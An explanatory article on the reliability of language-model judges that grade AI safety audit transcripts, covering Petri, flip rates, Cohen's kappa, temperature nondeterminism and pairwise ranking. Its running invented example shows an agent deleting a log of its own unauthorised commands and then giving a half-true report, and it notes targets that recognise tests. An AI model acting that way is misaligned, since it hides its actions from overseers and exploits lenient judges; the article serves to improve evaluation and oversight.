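# How consistently language models grade AI safety evaluation transcripts

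## What a judge does, and what consistency means

Companies that build language models, and the government institutes that check them, test for dangerous or dishonest behaviour by giving a model trial conversations and tasks and recording what it does. The full record of one test, called a transcript, contains the prompts, the replies of the model being tested (the target model) and, if it is an agent that can run commands or send email, its tool calls and their results. A round of testing can produce thousands of transcripts, each often tens of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words) long. People cannot read that much for every new model, so testers give the transcripts to a second language model, the judge, along with a rubric, which consists of written criteria and a scale for applying them. The judge's output for one query is called its verdict.

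A verdict is useful only if it depends on the target's behaviour and little else. A language model does not always give the same answer to the same question, and small changes in wording or layout can change its answer. A judge may also consistently give the wrong answer. "Consistency" can therefore refer to several properties, and each needs its own test.

### How Petri produces and grades a transcript

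Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool of the same name that automates the process with three language models: a target, a judge and an auditor that stages the test. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation non-profit, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026).

A test begins with a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of the situation the auditor should create. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* works through one example, in which the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode and tries to get the target to support destructive plans. The auditor writes the target's system message (its standing instructions), declares any tools the scenario needs and sends the first user message. When the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the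 result, and no real code runs. The two models then take turns until the auditor ends the conversation or reaches the limit, which is 30 turns by default. The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach. The target doesn't remember the abandoned branch, but the judge reads all the branches.

The judge receives the transcript with its messages numbered. For each dimension of the rubric, it returns a score from 1 to 10 and a written justification that cites particular messages. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 built-in dimensions, including sycophancy, concerning behaviour and awareness of being in a test. A higher score is worse on most of them. Anthropic designed the judge to pull quotations out of the transcript first and then write its summary and justifications from them, because it invented fewer details that way. A few dimensions grade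 the audit itself, for instance whether the auditor failed to set up a coherent scenario, and users should look at those before they trust the rest.

The criteria are often brief. In the older documentation, safety-research's *Scorer* gives a sample dimension for power-seeking that lists some behaviours to look for. It defines only the two ends of the scale, with 1 meaning no power-seeking and 10 meaning active attempts to acquire power, so the judge has to decide what separates a 4 from a 6. The same page warns that judge models may interpret criteria differently than their author intended and recommends checking a sample by hand.

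Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. These assessments examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic says the UK's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of how it evaluates models' tendency to sabotage AI research.

Judge scores also appear in the documents that accompany a model's release. In July 2026 Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its "automated behavioral audit", citing better scores than those of three other Claude models. Anthropic lists the audit as primary behavioural evidence, along with reports from pilot use and a review of training data. The audit includes a section of external comparisons that use Petri. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is unlikely given the alignment assessment. A month later,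 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 cited that report for the view that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, so the judge's scores are one of several inputs to that view.

### Labels, scores and choices

Petri's judge gives scores. A judge can instead give a label, which puts a transcript in a category such as deceptive or not deceptive. Labels and scores are both pointwise judgements, in which the judge grades one transcript on its own. In a pairwise judgement, it compares two transcripts and picks the worse one or declares a tie. Statistical ranking models can turn many of these pairwise choices into an order. AWS's *Rubric Based Judge*, the documentation of a commercial judge for text in general, covers all of these formats. An earlier version of that judge returned only a preference or a tie, and the newer one adds true/false answers or scores from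 1 to 5 on each criterion.

Testers often use a cut-off to convert scores into labels. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a judge that scores transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that the target recognised a test and acted on it. Anthropic's published figure counts transcripts that scored 6 or higher. For a case study on whistleblowing with Petri, the company counted only scores of 9 and 10. The cut-off affects how consistent a judge appears. If it is 6, a change in score from 5 to 6 reverses the label, while a change from 6 to 10 does not affect it.

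### Four questions about one transcript

Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, an extension that runs the target inside real coding software, could produce a transcript like this invented one. A company asks an agent to free disk space on a server and report what it removed. In message 14, the agent deletes a log file that recorded its own commands, including two it had no permission to run. In its closing report, message 19, the agent states that it "cleared temporary files and some logs". This is true but omits what the log contained. The rubric has two dimensions, deceptive behaviour and attempts to disable or bypass oversight, both modelled on samples in safety-research's *Customize judge*.

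Repeat consistency is how often the same judge gives the same verdict on the same input. If a tester sends this transcript to the same judge ten times, the deception scores might range from 3 to 7, and with a cut-off of 6 the judge would call the agent deceptive on some queries and honest on others. The flip rate is the share of repeated queries, or of pairs of them, in which the verdict changes. Both measure the judge only if the input is identical each time. Rerunning the whole audit produces a new conversation, in which the agent might never touch the log, and then a different score could be correct. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* gives a command that rescores a stored transcript without running the auditor or the target again, so a tester can separate the judge's variation from theirs.

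The tester can also change an irrelevant detail, such as the server's name or the order of the two dimensions, and check whether the judgement changes. In a pairwise judgement, the tester can swap which transcript comes first. A judge that favours one position regardless of content has position bias. Deciding what is irrelevant takes some care, because replacing the log with a folder of thumbnails would change how serious the deletion is. The other dimensions in a rubric may also affect a score. Anthropic observed, anecdotally, that judges sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned when the rubric explicitly ruled that out, and that adding "distractor" dimensions such as "disappointing" sometimes helped.

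Consistency also requires that verdicts on several transcripts fit together logically. Suppose the agent above is A, agent B deletes the same log and admits everything, and agent C leaves the log alone but falsely claims to have made a backup. If the judge finds A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, the verdicts form a cycle, and no ranking of the three agents agrees with all of them. This can happen even if the judge would repeat each verdict every time. Pointwise and pairwise verdicts can also conflict. For example, the judge might score A 7 for deception and B 4, but pick B as the more deceptive when it sees them side by side.

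A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. It might treat the word "logs" in message 19 as full disclosure and return a 2 on every query, though someone who knew what the file contained would probably object. To find the error, a tester needs evidence from outside the judge, such as the verdicts of careful human readers or transcripts in which the tester planted misbehaviour. Anthropic did this kind of check when it compared human labels with the judge in Bloom, a companion tool that Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes. Human readers can't always settle whether the judge is right, because the rubric has no rule for half-disclosures and, as Anthropic accepts, reasonable people disagree about what counts as misaligned.

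A judge that returned 1 for every transcript and a tie for every pair would pass the first three tests perfectly but would never detect a problem. High consistency is therefore weak evidence that a judge is right. Low consistency is stronger evidence of a problem, because a judge that gives the same transcript a 3 and a 7 for deception is wrong at least once.

### Noise, bias, reliability and validity

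Suppose careful reviewers agree on a deception score of 6 for the log-file transcript. One judge, queried five times, returns 4, 8, 6, 5 and 7. Its errors are noise because they vary from query to query, and here they cancel out, so the average score is exactly 6. Another judge returns 3 all five times. Its error is bias because it repeats on every query. Averaging over *n* independent queries divides the typical size of the noise by √*n*, so four queries halve it, but the second judge's average stays at 3 however many queries are used.

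Reliability is the degree to which a measurement stays the same when the thing it measures has not changed. It includes repeat consistency and steadiness under irrelevant changes. Validity is whether the verdict is right about the behaviour the tester wants to measure. The judge that always returns 3 is perfectly reliable on repeated queries, but its verdict is not valid. Some biases do show up as unreliability once the tester varies the right thing. For example, a tester can detect position bias by changing the order of two transcripts, but not by repeating the query with the order fixed.

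A judge's bias distorts some comparisons more than others. Meridian Labs advises users to look at differences between runs rather than absolute scores, and to keep the rubric fixed across the runs they compare. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds a reason unrelated to the judge: a model's average score depends on how many of the seeds could plausibly elicit the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. Comparing runs can also cancel bias. If a judge scores every transcript one point too low, the difference between an old model and a new one is still correct. But if the judge is lenient only towards half-disclosures, a new model that half-discloses where the old one lied outright will seem to have improved more than it has.

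### Percent agreement, Cohen's kappa and rare behaviours

The simplest way to compare two graders is percent agreement, the share of transcripts they label the same way. The graders can be two judges, a judge and a person, or one judge on two occasions. Percent agreement is simple to understand, but it is easy to misinterpret when the behaviour being graded is rare.

Take two judges that each flag 5% of 1,000 transcripts as deceptive and agree on 94% of them. These figures fix all four possible counts:

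| | Judge 2 flags | Judge 2 does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 flags | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Judge 1 does not flag | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Most of the 94% agreement between the two judges comes from transcripts that neither judge flagged. Of the 50 transcripts that Judge 1 flagged, Judge 2 flagged only 20.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each kept its own flag rate but flagged without regard to the other's verdicts. In this case both would flag a transcript with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and neither would flag it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.905, or 90.5%. Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was available:

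κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less. If both judges had flagged half of the transcripts and still agreed on 94%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.88. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with Judge 1 on 95% of the transcripts, more than Judge 2 does, but its kappa would be 0. Basic kappa suits labels, but on a ten-point scale it treats a 6 against a 7 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 10, so researchers comparing scores generally use weighted versions or correlations.

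Kappa depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose two judges each catch 90% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flag 2% of honest ones, with independent errors. If half of all transcripts are deceptive, the judges agree on 89% and kappa is about 0.78. If 1% are deceptive, agreement rises to 96% but kappa falls to about 0.27, even though the judges' error rates are the same. A kappa from a test set with plenty of bad behaviour therefore can't be assumed to hold in an audit where bad behaviour is rare.

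Serious misbehaviour should be rare in a model that is close to release, and when it is rare, even small error rates badly distort the results. Among 1,000 transcripts of which 10 are deceptive, either of these judges would flag about 9 of the 10 and about 20 of the 990 honest ones. Roughly two in three flags would be false alarms, and the flag rate would be 2.9% against a true rate of 1%. If the next model were deceptive half as often, in 0.5% of transcripts, the flag rate would drop only to 2.4%. If the new model's writing style also raised the judge's false-alarm rate from 2% to 2.5%, the flag rate would be 2.9% again, hiding the improvement.

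## Asking the same judge again: repeat consistency and uncertainty

Suppose a tester sends one transcript to the same judge many times and gets the label "unsafe" on 70% of the queries. Each verdict then behaves like the toss of a weighted coin that lands on "unsafe" with probability p = 0.7. The same is true of scores that have been converted into labels with a cut-off. In practice, the tester can't observe p directly and has only a few verdicts, often just one.

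### Flip rates and majority votes

If a judge returns "unsafe" with probability p and "safe" otherwise, two independent queries disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), because "unsafe" then "safe" and "safe" then "unsafe" each have probability p(1 − p). The chance of disagreement is 42% at p = 0.7, peaks at 50% at p = 0.5, and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

Researchers also use "flip rate" for other quantities, so rates from different studies are comparable only if the definitions match. Some use it for the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one, which for two labels is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Others use it for the share of transcripts on which k repeated queries don't all return the same verdict. For a single transcript, the probability of that is 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k. If p = 0.95, two queries disagree 9.5% of the time and 5% of verdicts differ from the most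 common one, but 20 queries include at least one disagreement 64% of the time.

One remedy is to query the judge an odd number of times and take the majority label. If each query returns "unsafe" with probability p = 0.7, the majority of five verdicts will be "unsafe" 84% of the time. This is the sum of the probabilities of getting three (0.309), four (0.360) or five (0.168) "unsafe" verdicts.

| Chance of "unsafe" on one query | Two queries disagree | Majority of 5 is "unsafe" | Majority of 11 is "unsafe" |
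|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 49.5% | 59% | 63% |
| 70% | 42% | 84% | 92% |
| 90% | 18% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Voting works well when the judge strongly favors one label. If the judge gives its more common label with probability p = 0.55 on each run, a majority vote of eleven runs returns that label only 63% of the time, and a tester would need about 270 votes to reach 95%. Reporting such a transcript as borderline makes more sense than continuing to vote on it.

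### Estimating uncertainty from a few repeats

A few repeats say less about p than one might expect. If a share p̂ of k queries come back "unsafe", a standard 95% interval for p, the Wilson interval, is

(p̂ + z²/2k ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/4k²)) / (1 + z²/k), with z = 1.96.

Four "unsafe" verdicts out of five give an interval from 38% to 96%, so the tester can't be confident that "unsafe" is the judge's more common label. Five out of five give an interval from 57% to 100%, and 16 out of 20 give one from 58% to 92%.

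Entropy measures the spread of verdicts in one number. For two labels, it is H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, where p is the share of verdicts with one of the labels. It is 0 when every verdict is the same, 0.88 at p = 0.7 and 1 for an even split. With two labels, entropy adds no information beyond p, but it is useful when the judge has three or more. If 60% of verdicts are "unsafe" and 40% are "safe", the entropy is 0.97 bits. If the 40% is instead split equally between "safe" and "unclear", the entropy rises to 1.37 bits, although 60% of verdicts are still "unsafe".

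A tester can use the entropy of a judge's repeated verdicts to decide which transcripts people should read. Conformal prediction sets, which replace a single verdict with a list of plausible ones, serve a similar purpose. Entropy calculated from five verdicts is only a rough guide and tends to be too low, because five queries often miss the rarer labels.

### What temperature controls

A language model writes one token at a time, computing a score for every possible next token, and the software turns these scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature determines how strongly the probabilities favour the top token. If a judge answers with a single word and picks "unsafe" with probability 0.7 at temperature 1, it picks "unsafe" with probability 0.84 at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero the software always takes the top token, a method called greedy decoding, so the answer should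 be "unsafe" every time.

Lower temperatures usually make judges more repeatable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 prompts and replies with different amounts of sycophancy, five times each at three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The average scores ranked the replies equally well at all three temperatures, with a correlation of about 0.88 with the intended level of sycophancy, but the extra noise at higher temperatures could easily push an individual score across a cut-off.

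Temperature has less effect in some other settings. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2's average marking error on physics questions barely changed across temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, though individual marks can change without moving the average. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), on grading software requirements, found that variation between runs remained substantial at temperatures of 0.0 and 0.3.

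Greedy decoding also hides how close a case was. A judge that picks "unsafe" 55% of the time at temperature 1 would pick it every time at temperature 0, so repeated runs would no longer show that the judge was nearly split. If the judge writes out its reasons first, greedy decoding follows only one line of reasoning, and its verdict may differ from the one most sampled lines would reach.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical verdicts

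Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of a sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server running a language model processes several users' requests together in a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects how the hardware splits up its sums. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how many other requests are in its batch.

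These differences are usually too small to affect the output. If the two most likely tokens have almost equal probabilities, though, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too. For a judge, those tokens could be "safe" and "unsafe", or two words early in its reasoning. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines, an AI company, that identifies varying server load as the main reason hosted models give different answers at temperature zero. Some models also route each token through only a few of their subnetworks, which is another possible source of variation.

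An experiment on clinical agents in *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) supports the load explanation. Twenty identical calls sent one at a time under greedy decoding always produced the same text, but when other requests were in progress, four of twelve test conditions produced more than one text.

A model's text can change between runs without changing the graded result. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), researchers restarted a server with default settings and ran the same tasks again. About 25% of the texts changed, but only 1.4% of the graded outcomes did, with a grading program that added no variation of its own. None of the texts changed in a special mode that keeps the arithmetic the same for every batch size. Testers who run an open-weight judge on their own hardware can use such a mode, but customers of a commercial service generally can't control its batching. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic”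 LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025) found that accuracy on hosted models varied by up to 15% between runs at settings meant to prevent variation.

On many recent models, testers can't set the temperature to zero. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) state that requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can fail if they specify a temperature. According to *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Kimi K2.6 rejects requests at temperature 0. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automated grading for programming coursework, reports that the GPT-5 models it used require a temperature of at least 1. In that study, each of four models graded the work of 23 students five times. The label for the grader's confidence changed between runs on 7.9% of questions for GPT-5 and 9.7% for GPT-5-mini, but never for GPT-4.1 at temperature zero.

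### Temperature in a safety grader

*Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined these problems in aisev, an open-source evaluation tool that Japan's AI Safety Institute released in September 2025 (Japan AISI, 2026). The aisev code called the grader without setting a temperature, so the provider's default of 1.0 applied. Some items near the boundary between pass and fail received different grades in identical runs, with disagreement of up to about 50% over 20 runs.

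Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flips but didn't eliminate them. Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers and examined seven borderline items closely. One or two of the seven still flipped when a further setting restricted the model to its most likely token. Seven items chosen for being borderline can't show how often the tool's verdicts flip overall, but they do show that a missing setting in a safety institute's published code could leave a pass-or-fail verdict close to chance. The paper recommends that evaluation tools report, alongside the scores, how much the grader's verdicts vary when it grades the same item again.

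### How often a judge changes its mind

The most detailed evidence from larger numbers of repeats per item comes from general text. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models as judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 tasks in categories such as coding, writing, reasoning and ethics. Each task had two good answers, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. At temperature 1.0, each judge compared the two answers 50 times in randomised order and scored each answer 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10, for a total of 8,700 calls across both judges.

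Here the flip rate is the share of trials in which the judge did not give its most common verdict. It averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. The judges were almost perfectly consistent on about half of the tasks, with an average flip rate of 2.9%, but averaged 23.6% on the rest. Each judge exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 tasks. The highest rate was 56%, and a rate above 50% is possible only because the judge could also declare a tie.

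Yagubyan takes the average to mean that about one in seven evaluations would change if someone ran them again. This is an underestimate, because two runs disagree more often than either one departs from the majority. Leaving ties aside, the average chance of disagreement would be between 14% and 24%. The random order of the answers also affects the result. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate of about 50%, even though it would repeat every verdict if the order stayed the same.

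The same problem complicates the follow-up test at temperature 0, which used ten trials per task. The average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though one task still reached 50%. The paper attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, but if the order still varied between trials, position bias could explain some of them. Rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning had a clearer effect, changing the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

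The paper also estimates how many repeats a tester needs. A single comparison matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Three comparisons reached about 90%, and eleven reached 95%. The abstract gives 15 as the number for high-variance tasks, but in the detailed results, 15 repeats reached only 90% on those tasks, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. Matching the 50-trial majority means only that the result is the judge's usual answer.

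From this, Yagubyan recommends a minimum of ten trials, rising to 20 for publication and 50 for high-stakes decisions such as releasing a model. The ten- and 20-trial recommendations are for temperature zero, but the numbers come from a curve measured at temperature 1. Repeats at temperature zero are often nearly identical, so a vote among them adds much less than a vote among the same number of independent draws.

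### Choosing a winner between near-equal answers

In the experiment, the average gap between the two answers' scores was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher overall. Yet when the judges compared the answers directly, they usually picked a winner. The paper concludes that a forced choice can make a trivial difference look decisive.

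The scale may be partly responsible. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which leaves little room to distinguish a good answer from a slightly better one, so a comparison might detect a real difference that the scores were too coarse to show. The high flip rates on some tasks with tiny score gaps support the paper's interpretation, at least for those tasks. Where the same answer won nearly every time, the coarse scale is just as plausible an explanation.

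Individual scores were noisy too. Random variation within tasks accounted for 44.7% of the total variance in scores, and a typical score had a 95% margin of error of about ±1.2 points. A tester who queried such a judge once would have little reason to treat an 8 as different from a 9.

It is unclear how well these figures apply to safety transcripts. Both judges are small models from one provider, and newer models have since superseded them. The paper deliberately used answers of similar quality, which makes flips more likely than in a comparison between an obvious lie and an honest report. But a judge can overlook more in a transcript of a long agentic task than in a short answer. The result most likely to carry over is that instability was concentrated in some tasks, so a tester can infer little about any particular transcript from an average flip rate.

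### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

A judge can also return the same verdict every time but give different reasons for it. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) studied this at Workday, a business software company, using two simulated human resources applications, one that drafts performance reviews and one that writes career statements. Four judge configurations answered yes-or-no questions about whether each text followed its instructions, writing a justification before each answer.

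To measure how stable the reasons were, a program extracted the central evidence from each justification. This was the word count for questions about length, the quotation for questions about a required phrase, and the judge's main assertion for questions about tone. The program then grouped equivalent evidence and calculated the share of runs in the largest group. Word counts of 155 and 156 fell into different groups.

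The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. Agreement on the reasons was above 90% for questions about finding specific items in the text, between 35% and 83% for subjective questions such as tone, and as low as 19% for questions that required counting. Many of the unstable counts would not have changed the verdict. If the limit is 200 words, a judge that counts 155 on one run and 170 on the next will correctly find the text within the limit both times. If the text has 198 words, errors of the same size would flip the verdict. Some of the disagreement on subjective questions may be differences in wording, because the grouping was strict.

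Safety testers could run a comparable check on the messages that a judge cites. On the log-file transcript from earlier, a judge might give a deception score of 7 twice, citing the misleading report in message 19 the first time and the deletion in message 14 the second. But the deletion belongs under the rubric's other dimension, bypassing oversight. A developer who read only one of the justifications might try to fix the wrong behaviour.

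### Judge noise and variation in the target

Rerunning a whole audit combines variation in the target model's replies with variation in the judge's grades. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) gives an idea of their relative size for single replies. Four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests 20 times each, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged each of the 70,080 replies to be a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

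Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 replies. With five replies per request at a fixed temperature, the average was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. A request was counted if even one reply got a different label from the others, so these percentages would be higher with more replies. They also depend on how the labels are defined. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average across all 20 replies fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

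The judge graded each reply once, so these figures combine the target's variation with the judge's. To isolate the judge's variation, Larsen looked for requests where all five replies at temperature zero were identical, character for character. Any difference in their labels had to come from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0. The labels differed on 1 of 643 such requests for Llama 3.1 8B and on 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen 2.5 had 81 flips at temperature zero in total, so the judge alone caused at least a ninth of them. The true share is probably higher, because replies that come out identical five times are likely to include many short, standard refusals, which are easier to grade than long, hedged answers.

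Grading saved transcripts repeatedly can't replace running the target again. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), researchers tested four versions of a model twice on 200 prompts using greedy decoding, then had a judge grade the saved replies from one run five times and took the majority label. This made the labels for that run more dependable, but the two runs still ranked the four versions differently because almost none of the replies were the same. One version had a low rate of unsafe replies in only one of the runs. The script also recorded failed judge calls as "safe", which could make a model look safer than it was, so testers should count failed calls separately.

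Individual flips can also cancel out. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), rerunning greedy decoding changed between 1.0% and 4.3% of verdicts on whether the model had refused, with nearly as many changing in one direction as in the other. The largest shift in the paper's main measure, a gap between rates, was 0.010. A few percent of random flips may not matter much to a tester who wants only an overall rate, but they matter a great deal to someone investigating one alarming transcript.

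### More repeats or more transcripts

A tester with a limited budget can query the judge again about the same transcripts or collect new ones. Suppose there are n independent transcripts and the judge scores each of them k times. The scores differ between transcripts because the target behaved differently, and they differ within a transcript because the judge is noisy. If σ_b² is the variance between transcripts and σ_w² the variance within them, then

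variance of the mean score = (σ_b² + σ_w²/k) / n.

Averaging k scores per transcript divides only the variance from the judge's noise by k, while averaging over n transcripts divides all the variance by n. The variance of the mean score therefore can't fall below σ_b²/n, where σ_b² is the variance between transcripts, however many times the tester repeats each query.

The scores in Yagubyan's experiment give a rough sense of scale, although they come from general text. The variance within tasks was 0.359, and the reported split implies a variance of about 0.444 between them. With these values, scoring 100 transcripts once each gives a mean with a standard error of 0.090 points. Scoring each transcript five times reduces the standard error to 0.072, and more repeats could not bring it below 0.067. Using the same 500 queries to score 500 different transcripts once each reduces it to 0.040.

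New transcripts cost more than new verdicts, because someone has to run the auditor and the target. If producing a transcript costs c_t and judging it once costs c_j, the most efficient number of repeats is

k = √((σ_w² / σ_b²) × (c_t / c_j)).

If the variances are the same and a transcript costs ten times as much as a verdict, k is 2.8, or about three repeats. Even then, a dozen repeats per transcript would be a poor use of money for estimating an average.

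The formula assumes that transcripts are independent, but conversations from the same seed instruction are not. Suppose a tester uses s seeds, runs r conversations from each and has each conversation judged k times. The variance of the mean score is then (σ_s² + σ_t²/r + σ_j²/(rk)) / s, where σ_s² is the variance between seeds, σ_t² is the variance in the target's behaviour between conversations from the same seed, and σ_j² is the variance from noise in the judge. If the seeds differ widely, only adding more seeds will reduce the variance much. But when a tester compares two models on the same seeds, much of the variation between seeds cancels out, so extra conversations and repeat judgments become more useful.

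Repeats are most useful when the decision concerns a particular transcript, such as one that might delay a release. Yagubyan suggests running five to ten trials on every transcript, then 20 to 50 on the uncertain ones. Scoring everything once and requerying only transcripts close to the cut-off would use fewer queries. The requeried transcripts should include scores on both sides of the cut-off, because requerying only those the judge flagged can remove false alarms but can't find bad transcripts that passed by luck.

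### Errors that survive repetition

A majority vote over repeated queries favors the label the judge gives most often, even when that label is wrong. Suppose an agent behaved honestly but the judge calls its transcript unsafe with probability 0.7. A single verdict is wrong 70% of the time, a majority of five is wrong 84% of the time, and a majority of eleven is wrong 92% of the time. Voting across different judges can correct this only if most of them don't make the same mistake.

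For the same reason, a tester can't detect bias from entropy or from an interval for p. Suppose the judge that misreads message 19 calls the log-file agent honest in all 20 queries. The entropy is then zero, and the 95% interval for the chance of an "honest" verdict is 84% to 100%. That interval describes what the judge will probably return next time, and it would be just as narrow if the agent had lied.

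## Comparing two transcripts instead of scoring one

Some of a judge's errors come from the scoring scale, because the judge may apply an undefined middle score differently from one transcript to the next. Testers can avoid the scale by showing the judge two transcripts and asking which is worse.

Scores also bunch together. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values. When two answers to the same prompt were of similar quality, it gave them the same score 66.5% of the time. A comparison needs no fixed scale, and *From Weights to Words* (2026) calls it more robust to drift because each verdict depends only on the two items being compared. According to *Who can we trust?* (2026), comparisons also tend to be more stable than scores and closer to human judgement.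 The direct tests described below have more mixed results.

Comparing two transcripts shows which is safer, but not how safe either one is. If one agent deletes a company's backups and another deletes the backups and lies about it, the first ranks as safer, though nobody should deploy either. The safest of 100 transcripts ranks first even if all 100 are dangerous. A tester deciding whether to release a model therefore needs more information, such as scores or a few reference transcripts whose severity people have already agreed on.

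### From win counts to a ranking

The usual way to turn comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each transcript i a strength θᵢ and assumes that the judge picks i over j with probability

P(i over j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

The probability that one transcript is picked over another is a logistic function of the difference in their strengths. Equal strengths give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. If the question is "which is worse?", the transcript with the highest strength is the worst one.

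Take the three agents from the server example: A half-disclosed the deletion, B admitted it and C lied about a backup. Suppose a tester asks a judge 15 times, for each pair, which agent was more deceptive:

| Pair | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| C and A | C 10, A 5 |
| A and B | A 10, B 5 |
| C and B | C 12, B 3 |

The judge picked C over A twice as often as the reverse, so e^θ for C should be twice that for A. By the same reasoning, A's should be twice B's. Setting B's to 1 makes A's 2 and C's 4, which predicts that C beats B in four out of five comparisons, matching the judge's 12 out of 15. The strengths are the natural logarithms of these numbers, 1.39 for C, 0.69 for A and 0 for B, so C ranks as the most deceptive. Based on the 15 verdicts between C and A alone, the 95% interval for C's chance of being picked over A is 42% to 85%, so the order of those two is still uncertain.

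Real counts rarely fit so neatly. Software then looks for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely, by maximising

Σ Wᵢⱼ log P(i over j),

where Wᵢⱼ is the number of times the judge picked i over j and the sum runs over every ordered pair. A transcript that wins all its comparisons has no finite best estimate, because a higher strength always fits slightly better, and analysts usually add a small penalty on extreme values.

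When every pair is compared the same number of times, counting wins ranks the agents in the same order as the model. The model is more useful when some pairs are compared more often than others. Suppose a fourth agent, D, meets only C and the judge picks D in 5 of 15 comparisons. D has won 33% of its comparisons and A has won 50%, but the model gives them equal strengths because D faced only the most deceptive agent.

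*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) points out that the data determine only differences between strengths. Adding 5 to every strength changes none of the probabilities, so the strengths give no absolute level, and the example could set B's to zero. The model also assumes that one list of strengths can explain all the verdicts, so it will produce a ranking even from verdicts that form cycles.

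### Elo ratings

Elo, a rating system from chess, uses the same logistic curve but updates the ratings after each comparison. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected result is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

and its new rating is R_A + K(S − E_A), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The two-to-one odds between C and A in the example correspond to about 120 points.

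Elo ratings depend on the order of the comparisons. Suppose transcripts A and B both start at 1,500, with K = 32. If A wins the first comparison, the ratings become 1,516 and 1,484. If B wins the second, A falls to about 1,498.5 and B rises to about 1,501.5, so B finishes ahead even though each has won once. Giving recent results more weight makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes, but a stored transcript stays the same, so a Bradley-Terry fit to all the verdicts at once is usually better.

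### The number of comparisons

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n transcripts, which is 4,950 for 100 transcripts and 499,500 for 1,000. Asking about each pair in both orders, to guard against position bias, doubles the number of queries. Each query also contains two transcripts, so a judge that compares every pair among 100 long agentic transcripts once reads each transcript 99 times.

Testers can compare a sample of pairs instead of every pair. If each of 100 transcripts is compared with ten others, 500 comparisons are enough, provided that chains of comparisons connect all the transcripts. *From Weights to Words* samples about 30 verdicts per option, so the total number of verdicts grows in proportion to the number of options. Sampling makes the results less certain, especially for transcripts that were never compared with each other.

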